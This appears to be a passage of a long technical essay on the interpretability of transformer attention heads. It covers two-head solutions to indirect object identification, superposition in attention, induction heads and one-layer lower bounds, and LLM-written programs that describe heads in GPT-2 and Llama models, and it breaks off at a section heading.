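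Between 5 and 25% of the texts that matched a rule also contained its distractor, and the features were less active in those texts on average. To check that the distractor was responsible, the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of matching texts. They tested first-layer features, whose activity fell further with each copy. The share of features that have a distractor is less clear. The paper gives it as over a quarter in one place, over a third in another, and a majority elsewhere. Some of this difference may arise because some figures cover only the first layer and others the whole model, since distractors were more common in higher layers.

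These figures come from a 12-layer model with feed-forward layers. Its first-layer heads read the tokens almost directly, as the heads of a one-layer model do, but the researchers measured features of a head's output rather than next-token predictions. A direct test would fit the best possible sum of bigrams and skip-trigrams to a one-layer language model and compare the two losses. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

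## How do two simple heads solve a task that looks like reasoning?

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Completing it correctly looks like reasoning about who is giving and who is receiving. This task, called indirect object identification, became a standard test case after a study of GPT-2 small traced the model's answers to a circuit with several kinds of heads in different layers. Adhikari found that one layer with two heads is enough for a model trained only on a stripped-down version of the task.

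### The task without the English

Adhikari reduced the sentence to five tokens: the BOS marker, three names and a final marker. The first two names differ, and the third repeats one of them. At the final marker, the model has to predict the name that occurs only once. After *John Mary John* the answer is *Mary*, and after *John Mary Mary* it is *John*. Six names make 30 ordered pairs, and each pair has two possible third names, so there are 60 sequences.

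The vocabulary has eight tokens, and the model's vectors have eight dimensions. The heads split those dimensions equally, so one head has eight value dimensions, while two heads have four each. The total number of weights is the same either way.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| No attention | 16.7% probability for each of the six names |
| One layer, one head | about 50% for each of the two names in the sequence |
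| One layer, two heads | 100% accuracy |
| One layer, two heads, no position vectors | about 70% accuracy |

Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so none were left for testing. The 100% accuracy shows only that the model fits its training data, and a model with several hundred weights might do that by memorising the sequences. Evidence that it learned a rule has to come from examining the heads.

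### What the trained heads do

Adhikari compared each head's output with the directions for the correct name, the incorrect name, their sum and their difference. The output of one head, which Adhikari calls the additive head, lay closest to the sum. The output of the other, the contrastive head, lay closest to the correct name minus the incorrect one. If $c$ and $w$ are the directions for the correct and incorrect names, adding these two directions gives $(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$, so the incorrect name cancels. The split is only approximate, because the contrastive head's output also has components along the correct name and the sum.

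To see how much the heads rely on position, Adhikari gave all six names the same averaged embedding. The additive head still attended to the first two names, so it is a positional head. The contrastive head attended mostly to the third name. With the real embeddings, it also seemed to attend to whichever of the first two names was not repeated. Adhikari calls this dynamic, as if the third name determined which of the first two the head attended to.

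A head in a one-layer model can't do that. The query at the final marker is the same in every sequence, and the model adds position vectors to the name embeddings. The score of name $a$ in place $p$ is therefore a number for the name plus a number for the place, $\alpha_a + \pi_p$. If the first two names are $a$ and $b$, the ratio of the attention they get is

$$e^{(\alpha_a + \pi_1) - (\alpha_b + \pi_2)}$$

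The third name doesn't appear in this formula, so the ratio of attention on the first name to attention on the second must be the same in *John Mary John* as in *John Mary Mary*.

However, the published attention maps are averages over many sequences, and an average can shift even when the ratio doesn't. As an invented example, suppose the exponential of the score is 4 for *John* and 1 for *Mary*, and that being in third place multiplies it by 4. The table ignores the two markers.

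| Sequence | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary John | 19% | 5% | 76% |
| Mary John Mary | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| **Average when the first name repeats** | **15%** | **25%** | **60%** |
| John Mary Mary | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| Mary John John | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| **Average when the second name repeats** | **25%** | **15%** | **60%** |

On average, the head gives more attention to the unrepeated name than to the first copy of the repeated one. But in the first two places, *John* always gets four times as much attention as *Mary*. The averages differ because a *John* in third place takes attention away from both earlier names, so the sequences in which *John* is the unrepeated name contribute more to the averages. The averaged maps don't show whether the trained head works like this.

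The contrastive head is the mixed head discussed earlier under negative copying, with an OV eigenvalue score of 0.55. Its QK circuit scores −0.65, against −0.06 for the additive head, and has one especially large negative eigenvalue, about −17.5. Adhikari interprets this as strong suppression. One reason for caution is that the eigenvalues depend on every row of the QK table, but only the final marker's row affects the result, because the model trains solely on its prediction at that marker.

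### Two simpler heads that would be enough

Two heads can solve the task. A copying head puts half its attention on each of the first two places, whatever names are there, and an equally strong negative copying head puts all its attention on the third place. This solution is not in Adhikari's paper, and the trained model might not use it.

| | Correct name | Repeated name | Absent names |
|---|---|---|---|
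| Copying head | +1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| Negative copying head | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **+1/2** | **−1/2** | **0** |

Making both OV circuits 20 times as strong changes the totals to 10, −10 and 0, which gives the correct name a probability above 99.9%.

Adhikari's heads have only four value dimensions each, too few to copy six names without also affecting the logits of other names. The solution still works if we represent the names as arrows. We divide them into two groups of three, give each group its own plane, and space the three arrows in each plane 120 degrees apart. We then set the effect of attending to one name on the logit of another to the dot product of their arrows, which is 1 for a name with itself, −1/2 for two names in the same group, and 0 for names in different groups. If the correct and repeated names share a group, their totals are 3/4 and −3/4, and every other name gets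 0. If they come from different groups, the correct name gets 1/2 and the runner-up gets 1/4. The correct name has the highest total in both cases, and larger weights widen the gap.

The trained heads resemble this solution in where they attend, at least when all names have the same embedding, but differ in what they write. The OV circuit of the negative copying head would score −1, while that of the trained contrastive head scores 0.55. The negative copying head would only lower the repeated name, whereas the contrastive head also raises the correct name.

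A single positional head can't replace the pair. Let its attention to the three places be $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, and suppose it changes the logit of an attended name by $\beta$ times the attention. Absent names get 0, so the correct name can have a higher logit than they do only if $\beta$ is positive. When the third name repeats the second, the first name is correct, which requires $A_1 > A_2 + A_3$. When the third repeats the first, the second is correct, which requires $A_2 > A_1 + A_3$. Adding the two inequalities gives $0 > 2A_3$, which is impossible because attention weights are never negative.

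A more elaborate OV table doesn't help. The six names are interchangeable in the task, so if some table worked, its average over every relabelling of the names would work too. In that averaged table, the effect of a name on itself is the same for every name, and the effect of one name on another is the same for every pair. Only the difference between these two effects matters, and that difference is $\beta$.

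This argument doesn't cover heads whose attention also depends on the names. Adhikari concludes more broadly that a single-head, one-layer model can't solve the task, but the evidence shows only that the trained model didn't solve it.

A similar calculation helps to explain the 70% accuracy without position vectors. Such a model can use only which names occurred and how often. If each head scores all names equally, a name that occurs twice gets twice the attention of one that occurs once, so the heads' combined effect on a name is proportional to how often it occurs. The model then predicts the repeated name if that effect is positive and an absent name if it is negative. The trained model presumably did better by scoring some names higher than others. Its 70% accuracy is still closer to guessing between two names than to solving the task, though Adhikari concludes from it that position vectors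 "are not strictly necessary" for learning the task.

### Can skip-trigrams do it?

According to Adhikari, the task needs computations that others have proven to be beyond bigram and skip-gram models. Whether this is true depends on what a skip-trigram may include. If the effect of an earlier token can depend on its position, the following sum solves the task. Here $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the three names, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise:

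$$\text{logit}_k = \tfrac{1}{2}[k = n_1] + \tfrac{1}{2}[k = n_2] - [k = n_3]$$

Each term depends on one earlier name and its place, and the final marker is always the same. These terms are the two-head solution written as a list of skip-trigrams. The attention weights in that solution are constant, so it doesn't depend on competition between tokens. The four-string language from the previous section is harder in this respect, because no sum of single-token effects can solve it, even if the effects depend on position.

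Without positions, Adhikari's statement is correct. A list that adds an effect for every occurrence fails for the reason just given, and a list that records only whether a name is present is the same for *John Mary John* and *John Mary Mary*.

The task is easier than it looks because the third name is always the wrong answer. In *John John Mary*, the name that occurs once is *Mary*, but the two-head solution would give *John* +1 and *Mary* −1. The training data has no such sequence, so success on the 60 sequences doesn't show that a model detects repeated names in general. Adhikari acknowledges that the study doesn't test other lengths or sentence structures. The paper also suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because those models perform many tasks at once. The fixed template may also explain the difference, since GPT-2 small has to find the names wherever they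 occur.

Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's query input reduced accuracy by about 100%, compared with about 93% for the value input and 27% for the key input. The abstract of the published version attributes the model's success primarily to query-key interactions, although the value input mattered almost as much as the query. The query's importance makes sense because, once the first layer has written information about the third name into it, the second head can use that information to choose between the first two names.

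### One head predicts and another cancels

In the two-head method from the previous section, one head predicts "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", and the other cancels the prediction unless "keep" is present. The solution to the name task also combines a head that adds something with one that subtracts it. When Anthropic's researchers first trained models on skip-trigrams of this kind, they interpreted the results differently.

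The researchers were looking for superposition in attention heads. Superposition usually means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles. The features interfere slightly, but this does little harm if only a few are active at a time. They suspected that a layer could similarly hold more attention patterns than it has heads.

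The researchers chose skip-trigrams that share a source because a single head attending to that source can't distinguish between them, so each skip-trigram seemed to need its own head. When models with too few heads spread each skip-trigram over several heads, the researchers interpreted this as superposition. They also warned that studying one head in isolation could be misleading, which is still good advice whether or not "superposition" is the right name.

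Two months later, after finding the two-head method, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they were no longer certain the example was superposition in the strict sense. If two heads are enough, the model doesn't need superposition to make up for a shortage of heads.

Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher, later described the method as one copying head and one negative copying head. This uses "copying" loosely, because the predicting head attends to "in" and raises the logit for "mind", not "in". An OV table that contains only links of this kind has no nonzero eigenvalues, so its eigenvalue score is 0 divided by 0. The method works because the two OV tables are exact opposites, so their effects cancel whenever both heads attend to the same token. If the attention score for "keep" is 5 higher than the current token's in the cancelling head, that head gives the current token only 0.7%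 of its attention, and almost all of the prediction remains.

### When is it superposition?

In *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Chan (2024) separates the observation that a neuron or head responds to several unrelated things, called polysemanticity, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. One of the post's examples is a small network that learns to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. A natural method uses the identity

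$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$$

The network's neurons look polysemantic because they respond to both numbers, but it has only two quantities to represent and plenty of neurons for them. Adhikari's heads are similar. Each head affects the logits of both names, but there are only two quantities, the sum and the difference, with one for each head. Chan does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

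A later toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is a better example of superposition in heads. The researchers generated data with five artificial heads, each with its own attention patterns and OV circuit, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with two heads. The model could only choose how much of each original head to mix into each of its own. Original head $i$ thus gets an arrow $m_i$ with two coordinates, one for each new head. Multiplying out the mixture gives

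$$\text{output} = \sum_i \sum_j (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i\, V_j$$

where $A_i$ stands for the attention pattern of original head $i$ and $V_j$ for what original head $j$ writes. The terms with $i = j$ are the intended ones. In the others, the model attends where one head would and writes what another would, much as it does in the error "keep in bay".

At most two arrows in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so five must interfere. If they were evenly spaced and of length 1, neighbouring arrows would have a dot product of 0.31 and non-neighbouring arrows would have −0.81. This interference has little effect when most entries of the attention patterns and OV circuits are zero, because the unwanted terms then usually vanish. Setting negative outputs to zero at the end removes some of what remains. Consistent with this, the researchers tended not to find superposition when the OV circuits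 had few zeros.

Unlike a real layer, the model receives the attention patterns as input and adds them up without a softmax, so attention weights can be negative and more attention to one token doesn't mean less for the others. Heads can share features in this way in this simplified setting. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, has since reported evidence of such sharing in an 18-layer language model.

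### Two follow-ups

Greenspan and Wynroe responded to Anthropic's first note with the task, described in the previous section, in which two heads rank four signal tokens in opposite orders. They saw it as another kind of superposition because what a head should write depends on tokens it isn't attending to. Chan objected that a single head can solve the task by addition, so each of the two heads did roughly half of one job, whereas superposition would mean several jobs per head.

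One of the pair later agreed that they had used the term loosely and said the work seemed much less impressive in retrospect, but defended part of it in the same reply, arguing that the model does rely on competition between tokens when it has two heads with a single value dimension each. That version had also solved the task perfectly.

Even in that case, addition would be enough in principle. Suppose the two heads supply the two coordinates of an arrow, and the four signals have arrows of equal length at 0, 40, 100 and 170 degrees. The sum of two such arrows points halfway between them, so the ten possible pairs, including a signal paired with itself, have ten different directions: 0, 20, 40, 50, 70, 85, 100, 105, 135 and 170 degrees. If each answer's logit is largest when the sum points in that answer's direction, the right answer always has the largest logit, although directions only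 5 degrees apart require large weights. So the trained models may have used competition, but the task doesn't require it.

Another group tried to undo the sharing with a layer they called a gated attention block. They gave it twice as many heads as the original layer and trained it to reproduce that layer's output. Each new head has a gate, a number between 0 and 1, for every destination-source pair, and training penalises the layer for opening several heads' gates on the same pair. In one test, the original model had four heads and five learned skip-trigrams that shared a source. Four of the skip-trigrams depended on a single head each, and the fifth depended on all four heads. In the eight-head replacement, each skip-trigram had its own head.

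The test behind this result doesn't check what the model predicts when the shared source is absent. The group assigned a skip-trigram to a head if the model still predicted the right continuation with any of the other heads switched off. In Anthropic's two-head method, the predicting head passes this test for every skip-trigram, because its predictions remain when the cancelling head is switched off. But without the cancelling head, the model would also predict "mind" after "in" when "keep" was absent. A test of what a head does alone should therefore include texts without the shared source.

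### Opposite heads elsewhere

Pairs of opposite heads also appear in models that learn a numerical rule from examples. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), a model sees several inputs $x_i$ with their outputs $y_i$, all from the same hidden linear rule, and has to predict the output for a new input. Training produces a positive head and a negative head. Let $z_i$ be the similarity between $x_i$ and the new input. With $n$ examples and small attention scores, the attention weights of the two heads are approximately

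$$\frac{1}{n}\big(1 + \varepsilon (z_i - \bar z)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{n}\big(1 - \varepsilon (z_i - \bar z)\big)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average similarity and $\varepsilon$ is a small number set by the weights. Either head alone mostly returns the average of all the outputs. Their OV effects have opposite signs, so the averages cancel and the model is left with

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{n} \sum_i (z_i - \bar z)\, y_i$$

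The computation consists of two weighted averages and a subtraction. Its result is essentially what a linear model would predict after one step of gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, so the model appears to be training a smaller model on the examples.

When a model learns two such rules and has enough heads, each rule gets its own pair, which takes four heads in total. If the model has only three, one is positive, one is negative, and the third is positive for one rule and negative for the other. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* calls this superposition.

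In larger models, a negative head can respond to what earlier layers predict. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) studied a head near the end of GPT-2 small that lowers a token's logit if the token appeared earlier in the text and earlier layers are already predicting it. This counteracts naive copying and makes the model's probabilities more accurate overall. It also explains why studies of narrow tasks kept finding heads that seemed to favour the wrong answer. In a one-layer model, a negative head can cancel what another head adds, but its output can't depend on that head's output because both read the same input in parallel.

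## What can one layer not do?

A copying head in a one-layer model makes an earlier token more likely wherever the head's weights encode that the token would fit. Induction instead finds the previous occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text contains "A B", induction predicts B when A appears again. This rule doesn't require a stored entry for the pair, so it works equally well for invented names and random strings.

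*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the stage of training in which induction heads form. The predictions improved where phrases repeated, as in the last token of "The Dursleys". They got worse for "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A copying head would not cause this error, since it doesn't track what followed "Mrs".

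However, one correct answer is weak evidence of induction. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) illustrates the task with the string "baebcabebdea". The string ends in "a", and the previous "a" was followed by "b", so the answer is "b". But "b" is also the most common letter in the string, so a head that attended equally to every letter and copied what it saw would favour "b" too. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually fit doesn't help.

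### Two layers, step by step

Suppose the text is "C A B D A", and the model should predict B. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes the identity of the preceding token into each position, so the position of B also carries the information "preceded by A". In the second layer, another head attends from the last A to the position with that information and copies its token, B. The scores below are invented.

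| Source token | Preceding token, from layer 1 | Score from the last A | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | none | 0 | under 0.01% |
| A | C | 0 | under 0.01% |
| B | A | 10 | 99.98% |
| D | B | 0 | under 0.01% |
| A (current) | D | 0 | under 0.01% |

B's own identity has no effect on the score here, but it is what the OV circuit copies.

In one layer, the attention score between the last A and B can depend only on those two tokens and their positions. The score would be the same if the text were "C D B A A", where B no longer follows A. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that B and the second A initially have no information in common.

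Researchers trained a two-layer model with one head per layer and worked out its mechanism from the weights. The first layer's attention scores came mainly from a table linking each position to the one before it. The second layer matched the current token with the token the first layer had retrieved. In a simplified version of the model, only three adjustable quantities grew during training, one for each of these steps and one for the output. When they fixed all the others at zero, the induction head still formed, and slightly sooner.

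Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of another two-layer method. A first head attends to earlier copies of the current token and retrieves their positions. A second head shifts those positions forward by one and attends there. This method changes the query at the destination, whereas the first method changes the key at the source. Both need one head to use another's output.

A model can also match more than one token of history. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) construct a two-layer model whose first layer has one positional head for each distance up to $k$ tokens back. The second layer scores every earlier position by how many of its $k$ preceding tokens match the current context. With moderate weights, partial matches also count, which helps when the full context has never occurred before.

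### Looking five back

A single layer can imitate induction if the text is regular enough. In a text that repeats every six tokens, the next token is always the same as the one five positions back. A positional head that attends there and copies will be right every time after the first block, without comparing any tokens. Changing the block length exposes it:

| Block length | Text so far | Five back | Correct next letter |
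|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ABCDE A | A | B |
| 6 | ABCDEF A | B | B |
| 7 | ABCDEFG A | C | B |
| 12 | ABCDEFGHIJKL A | H | B |

An induction head would predict B in every row.

Which rule a model learns depends on its training data. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) finds that after one step of training, a small model's attention weights are the sum of two parts, one that attends by position and one that matches tokens. The balance between them depends on how varied the distances in the data are and on how many different tokens can trigger a match, because the matching part weakens as that number grows.

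One researcher trained small attention-only models, with four heads per layer, on this kind of text, a random block of six letters written four times. The one-layer model learned to copy roughly the last ten letters, with a preference for recent ones, while its direct path lowered the logit of the current letter. This narrows down the candidates for the next letter but doesn't identify it. A second one-layer model had smeared keys, a modification described below that gives each token some information about the previous one. Two of its heads copied the letter five back, and the other two suppressed the most recent letters.

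In these texts, attention to the letter five back fits both the fixed-offset imitation and an induction head, because the letter after the previous occurrence of the current letter is also five back unless a letter occurs twice within the block. The attention pattern on such texts therefore can't show which rule the model follows.

A test on texts of a different form is more informative. The researcher showed the models two different blocks, such as "XYZRST" and "ABCDEF", then measured the loss on the next 12 letters when either the first or the second block repeated. Guessing evenly among 26 letters would give a loss of 3.26.

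| Model | First block repeats | Second block repeats |
|---|---|---|
| One layer with smeared keys | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Two layers | 0.73 | 6.42 |

A head that only attended five positions back would get the first six letters wrong whenever the first block returned. An induction head would predict both continuations correctly except where one block ends and another begins. The smeared model's losses fit an induction head better. The losses on the two continuations differ by a total of about 3 over the 12 letters, which is roughly the loss from one wrong prediction. An induction head would make one more mistake when the first block returned, because it would predict A after T.

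The two-layer model did much worse than guessing when the second block repeated, although an induction head would have predicted the repeat easily. The researcher tentatively suggests that this model suppressed the last four to six letters and copied the first earlier instance of the next letter. That works on the training texts, where the next letter is rarely one of the last few. So a second layer makes induction possible, but a model may still learn something else. All three models were tiny, with 5,000 to 10,000 weights, and the task did little to favor a general rule.

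### Smeared keys

If one layer fails because B's key says nothing about the A before it, then putting that information into the key should help. Olsson and colleagues did this by replacing the key $k_j$ of each token with a mixture of its own key and the previous token's:

$$k_j' = \sigma\, k_j + (1 - \sigma)\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\sigma$, a number between 0 and 1, and the first token keeps its ordinary key.

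Suppose the last A in "C A B D A" is attending to the sequence, and a match with A is worth a score of 20. With $\sigma = 0.1$, B scores 18 because its key includes nine tenths of the previous token's key. The two As score 2 each, so almost all the attention goes to B. With $\sigma = 0.5$, all three score 10, and a copying head would give A twice as much support as B. The head therefore has to learn to use mostly the previous token's key.

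To see whether this made a difference, Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They call this difference the in-context learning score, since a model that learns from the text should predict later tokens better. In ordinary models with two or more layers, the difference rose early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Ordinary one-layer models never made this jump or formed induction heads. With smeared keys, one-layer models made the jump, and two-layer models made it sooner.

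This is good evidence that the missing information was the obstacle, because the models otherwise had the same proportions and training. It also shows that copying alone isn't enough for the larger improvement, since ordinary one-layer models have copying heads too. However, the score doesn't measure matching directly, because anything that makes later tokens easier to predict raises it. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the improvement, but warn that large models may also use other mechanisms.

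*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) extends the idea by mixing both keys and values with those of the previous token. It proves that one such layer with a single head can express induction. It compares this with the construction for ordinary attention in *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024), which needs two layers with one head each and vectors twice as long.

### How big would one layer have to be?

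The argument about missing information concerns a single score. It doesn't prove that one layer can't perform induction, because several heads that compete for attention can together compute things that no single score reveals. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, give a proof, but it allows an exception for very large layers. If a one-layer transformer has $h$ heads, vectors with $m$ entries and $p$ bits of precision per number, and it performs induction correctly on every text of length $n$ over an alphabet of three symbols, then

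$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n$$

for some fixed positive number $c$. The required size thus grows in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length are enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to $\log n$.

The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. The single message she can send him must contain at least $k$ bits in the worst case, since otherwise two different lists would produce the same message and Bob would sometimes be wrong.

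They can now write a text together. Bob puts "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before each of Alice's other bits, and the text ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0 and 1 and Bob wants the second, the text is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". Induction finds the earlier "?" and outputs the 0 that follows it, which is the bit Bob wanted.

In one layer, a head's output is a weighted average over all positions. Alice can summarise her share of it with $m$ numbers for the average of her own values and one more for the logarithm of their total weight. Bob then adds his share and finishes the computation. Across $h$ heads, Alice sends Bob about $hm$ numbers of limited precision, and if these hold fewer than $k$ bits in total, he can't always be right. In a two-layer model, the first layer lets Alice's positions take in information from Bob's, so she can no longer prepare her summary without him.

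The result holds for any way of encoding positions and for any further processing of the final position after attention, including a feed-forward layer. But it only concerns being right on every possible text, and a model below the bound may still be right most of the time. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) points out that similar arguments apply to recognizing correctly nested brackets.

The bound also doesn't explain why Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models had no induction heads. Those models read at most 2,048 tokens, so Alice's list would have about 1,000 bits. At 16 bits per number, the 64 value numbers of a single head can hold 1,024 bits. The models had 12 heads, which is more than enough room for the list. A better explanation is that an attention-only model can only add up the heads' outputs and multiply the sum by a fixed matrix, whereas the theorem allows any function of those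 outputs.

This argument also fails with unlimited precision, because a single number could then store the whole text. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) proves a limit that doesn't depend on precision, for a related task. The input lists the values of a function $\phi$ on the numbers 1 to $n$, and the model has to determine whether $\phi(\phi(1))$ equals 1. This takes two lookups, and the second depends on the result of the first. In a one-layer model, the size of either the vectors or the final feed-forward network must grow as a power of $n$. Not every task has such a limit, since one layer of fixed size can recognise palindromes if precision is unlimited.

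### Copying zeros and ones

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that no one-layer transformer with shift-invariant positions can copy every string of up to five zeros and ones. The model reads a fixed prefix, the string and a fixed delimiter, then has to write the string again. Shift-invariant means that position affects attention only through the distance between two tokens, as in rotary embeddings. The theorem holds for models of any size, but it doesn't cover learned position vectors, which distinguish the tenth position from the twentieth directly.

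How far back the model has to look depends on the length of the string. With a three-token delimiter, it has to look seven tokens back from the position where it makes each prediction if the string has five symbols, and six back if it has four, so a fixed offset won't work. Simple matching won't work either. In "01011", the pair "01" occurs twice, first before a 0 and then before a 1, so knowing the last two symbols isn't enough to determine the next.

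Two layers with rotary embeddings can copy strings perfectly up to a maximum length that increases with the size of the weights. Roughly, the first layer can compute each token's position relative to the prefix and the delimiter, and the second can use this to align the two strings. But when Wen and colleagues trained a small two-layer model, it combined this method with matching the local context. It still made mistakes on strings within its training length, where its last head periodically attended to the wrong tokens.

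They also made one layer sufficient by giving each token a row and a column instead of a single position, with a new row starting at every line break. When the string and its copy are on separate lines, each symbol is in the same column as its copy, whatever the length of the string. A one-layer model trained on strings of up to 100 symbols then copied strings more than 1,000 times as long without error. The model still attends at a fixed offset and copies. This rule, which only imitates induction in text with blocks of six, is correct here because the new coordinates make the offset constant.

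### Why the layout of a lookup table matters

*Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)* (Strobl, Angluin and Frank, 2025) studies a task even closer to induction. The input is a lookup table of keys and values followed by one key, and the model must output that key's value. The paper compares five ways of writing the table. The examples below describe the function that maps 0 to 2, 1 to 0 and 2 to 1. Brackets mark a key and value that share one position.

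| Layout | Example | Can a small one-layer model do it? | Best accuracy with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only, in order | 2 0 1 | yes | 99.9% (100 keys) |
| Key and value together, in order | (0,2) (1,0) (2,1) | yes | 100% (100 keys) |
| Key and value together, shuffled | (2,1) (0,2) (1,0) | yes | 100% (100 keys) |
| Key then value, in order | 0 2 1 0 2 1 | yes | 100% (100 keys) |
| Key then value, shuffled | 2 1 0 2 1 0 | no | 69.8% (20 keys) |

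In the first and fourth layouts, a value's position identifies its key, so the head can match positions. In the second and third, the key and the value are in the same vector, so the head can match the key and copy the value. The last layout is the only one where the key is available solely from the neighbouring token, as with A and B in induction. Two layers reached 100% on this layout with 20 keys.

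For this last layout, Strobl and colleagues adapt Sanford and colleagues' proof to show that $hmp$ must be at least $\tfrac{1}{3} n \log_2 n$, where $n$ is now the number of keys. They also show that one layer of about that size is enough. Their construction gives each input position its own entry in the head's output and encodes the token there in its attention weight. The head passes on the entire input without selecting any part of it, and a large feed-forward network looks up the answer. If the head could attend only to its highest-scoring position, or equally to several tied for highest, no one-layer model of any size could solve the task with four or more keys.

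The experiments don't test the bound itself, because with 20 keys the bound requires $hmp$ to be at least 29, which a single head with vectors of 32 numbers easily exceeds. The one-layer models must have failed for other reasons, such as feed-forward networks that were too small or training that didn't find a solution. Two-layer models also failed with 20 keys and vectors of 100 numbers, where their accuracy never rose above about 5%, the level of guessing.

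Training can fail to teach a one-layer model a task that one layer is able to do. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer models on sequences in which each token depended only on the one before, according to a fixed rule. The models could have learned the rule as bigram statistics, but they often got stuck predicting each token by its overall frequency. A one-layer model's failure on a task is therefore weak evidence that one layer can't do it.

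### Two heads in sequence

A researcher recently claimed in a forum post to have found induction heads in a single layer, but the layer was not an ordinary one. The researcher argued that induction requires two heads, one reading the other's output, but doesn't strictly require two layers. To show this, they compared a two-layer model with two kinds of "one-layer" model. In the ordinary kind, both heads read the same input, and the model did not learn induction. In the other kind, the second head also reads what the first has written. That model learned induction, and began to do so slightly earlier than the two-layer model.

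The researcher is right that composition is what matters, and Olsson and colleagues had already given its absence as the reason one layer fails. But "two attention layers" normally means two heads in sequence. The logit equation of a one-layer model assumes that no head reads another's output, so it doesn't describe the sequential model. The lower bounds for one layer don't apply to that model either.

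The task doesn't require induction either. Each training text repeats one random block of between 16 and 48 tokens. Because the length varies, no single offset works for all texts. But a commenter pointed out that a model could work out the block's length from the text and then copy from that distance. The researcher agreed that the data allow this and cited attention patterns and ablations to show which method the model used.

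The ordinary one-layer model learned a cruder shortcut, in which its heads spread their attention over a broad band of positions about one block back. Its loss on the repeated part fell from about 5.7, roughly the level of guessing among 256 tokens, to 2.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 6% on the correct token. The share of attention on the positions an induction head would attend to levelled off at about 0.06. Both figures are what one would expect if the heads copied everything in the band without singling out the correct token.

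A high score on the same measure is not conclusive evidence of induction in the sequential model. In a periodic text, the token after the previous occurrence of the current one is also a fixed distance back, except when a token happens to repeat within a block. Induction and copying at an inferred distance therefore produce the same pattern. A better test would repeat pairs of tokens, A followed by B, at irregular distances within one text, with random tokens in between. The model would then have no block length to infer and would have to find the earlier A to predict B.

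## Do the same templates describe heads in larger models?

Many heads in large models still attend to a few familiar positions, such as the previous token, the first token or an earlier copy of the current one. Hayes and colleagues tested how many heads a short rule can describe by having a language model write rules for the heads in the 12-layer GPT-2, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3B. They found BERT's heads, which can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, much harder to describe.

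The researchers ran each model on simple short stories and recorded the attention weights of every head. For each head, Claude Sonnet 4 received a summary of the strongest links between tokens and wrote a Python function that takes only the text and returns a full table of attention weights. The function could call a grammar parser. After one round of feedback on the best and worst examples, they kept whichever version fitted better. This produced 1,664 programs, one per head, for about $150.

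### Scoring a program

The score is the overlap between the head's real attention weights $A$ and the program's weights $\hat A$, known as intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the previous token and 0.2 to the first, while the program gives all of its attention to the previous token. The minima add up to 0.8 and the maxima to 1.2, so the score is 67%. Each row of both attention tables sums to 1, so a program that matches a share $m$ of the head's attention always scores $m/(2-m)$. The last column below uses this formula to convert the mean scores to shares, which are approximate because the scores are averages.

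| Model | Heads | Mean score of best program | Attention in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 69% | 82% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 74% | 85% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | 88% |

Each head was matched with the best-fitting program in the whole collection, which Claude had usually written for a different head (in 95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama). So a few general rules fit many heads, which is encouraging. However, choosing from the whole collection complicates the trend in the table, which Hayes and colleagues tentatively attribute to heads in larger models having narrower roles. When each head was matched with the program written for it, the mean was 46% for GPT-2 and 28% for TinyLlama, so the larger model fitted worse. The paper's appendix also gives lower means for the best programs than the table does, 61% and 67%.

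### Replacing heads with programs

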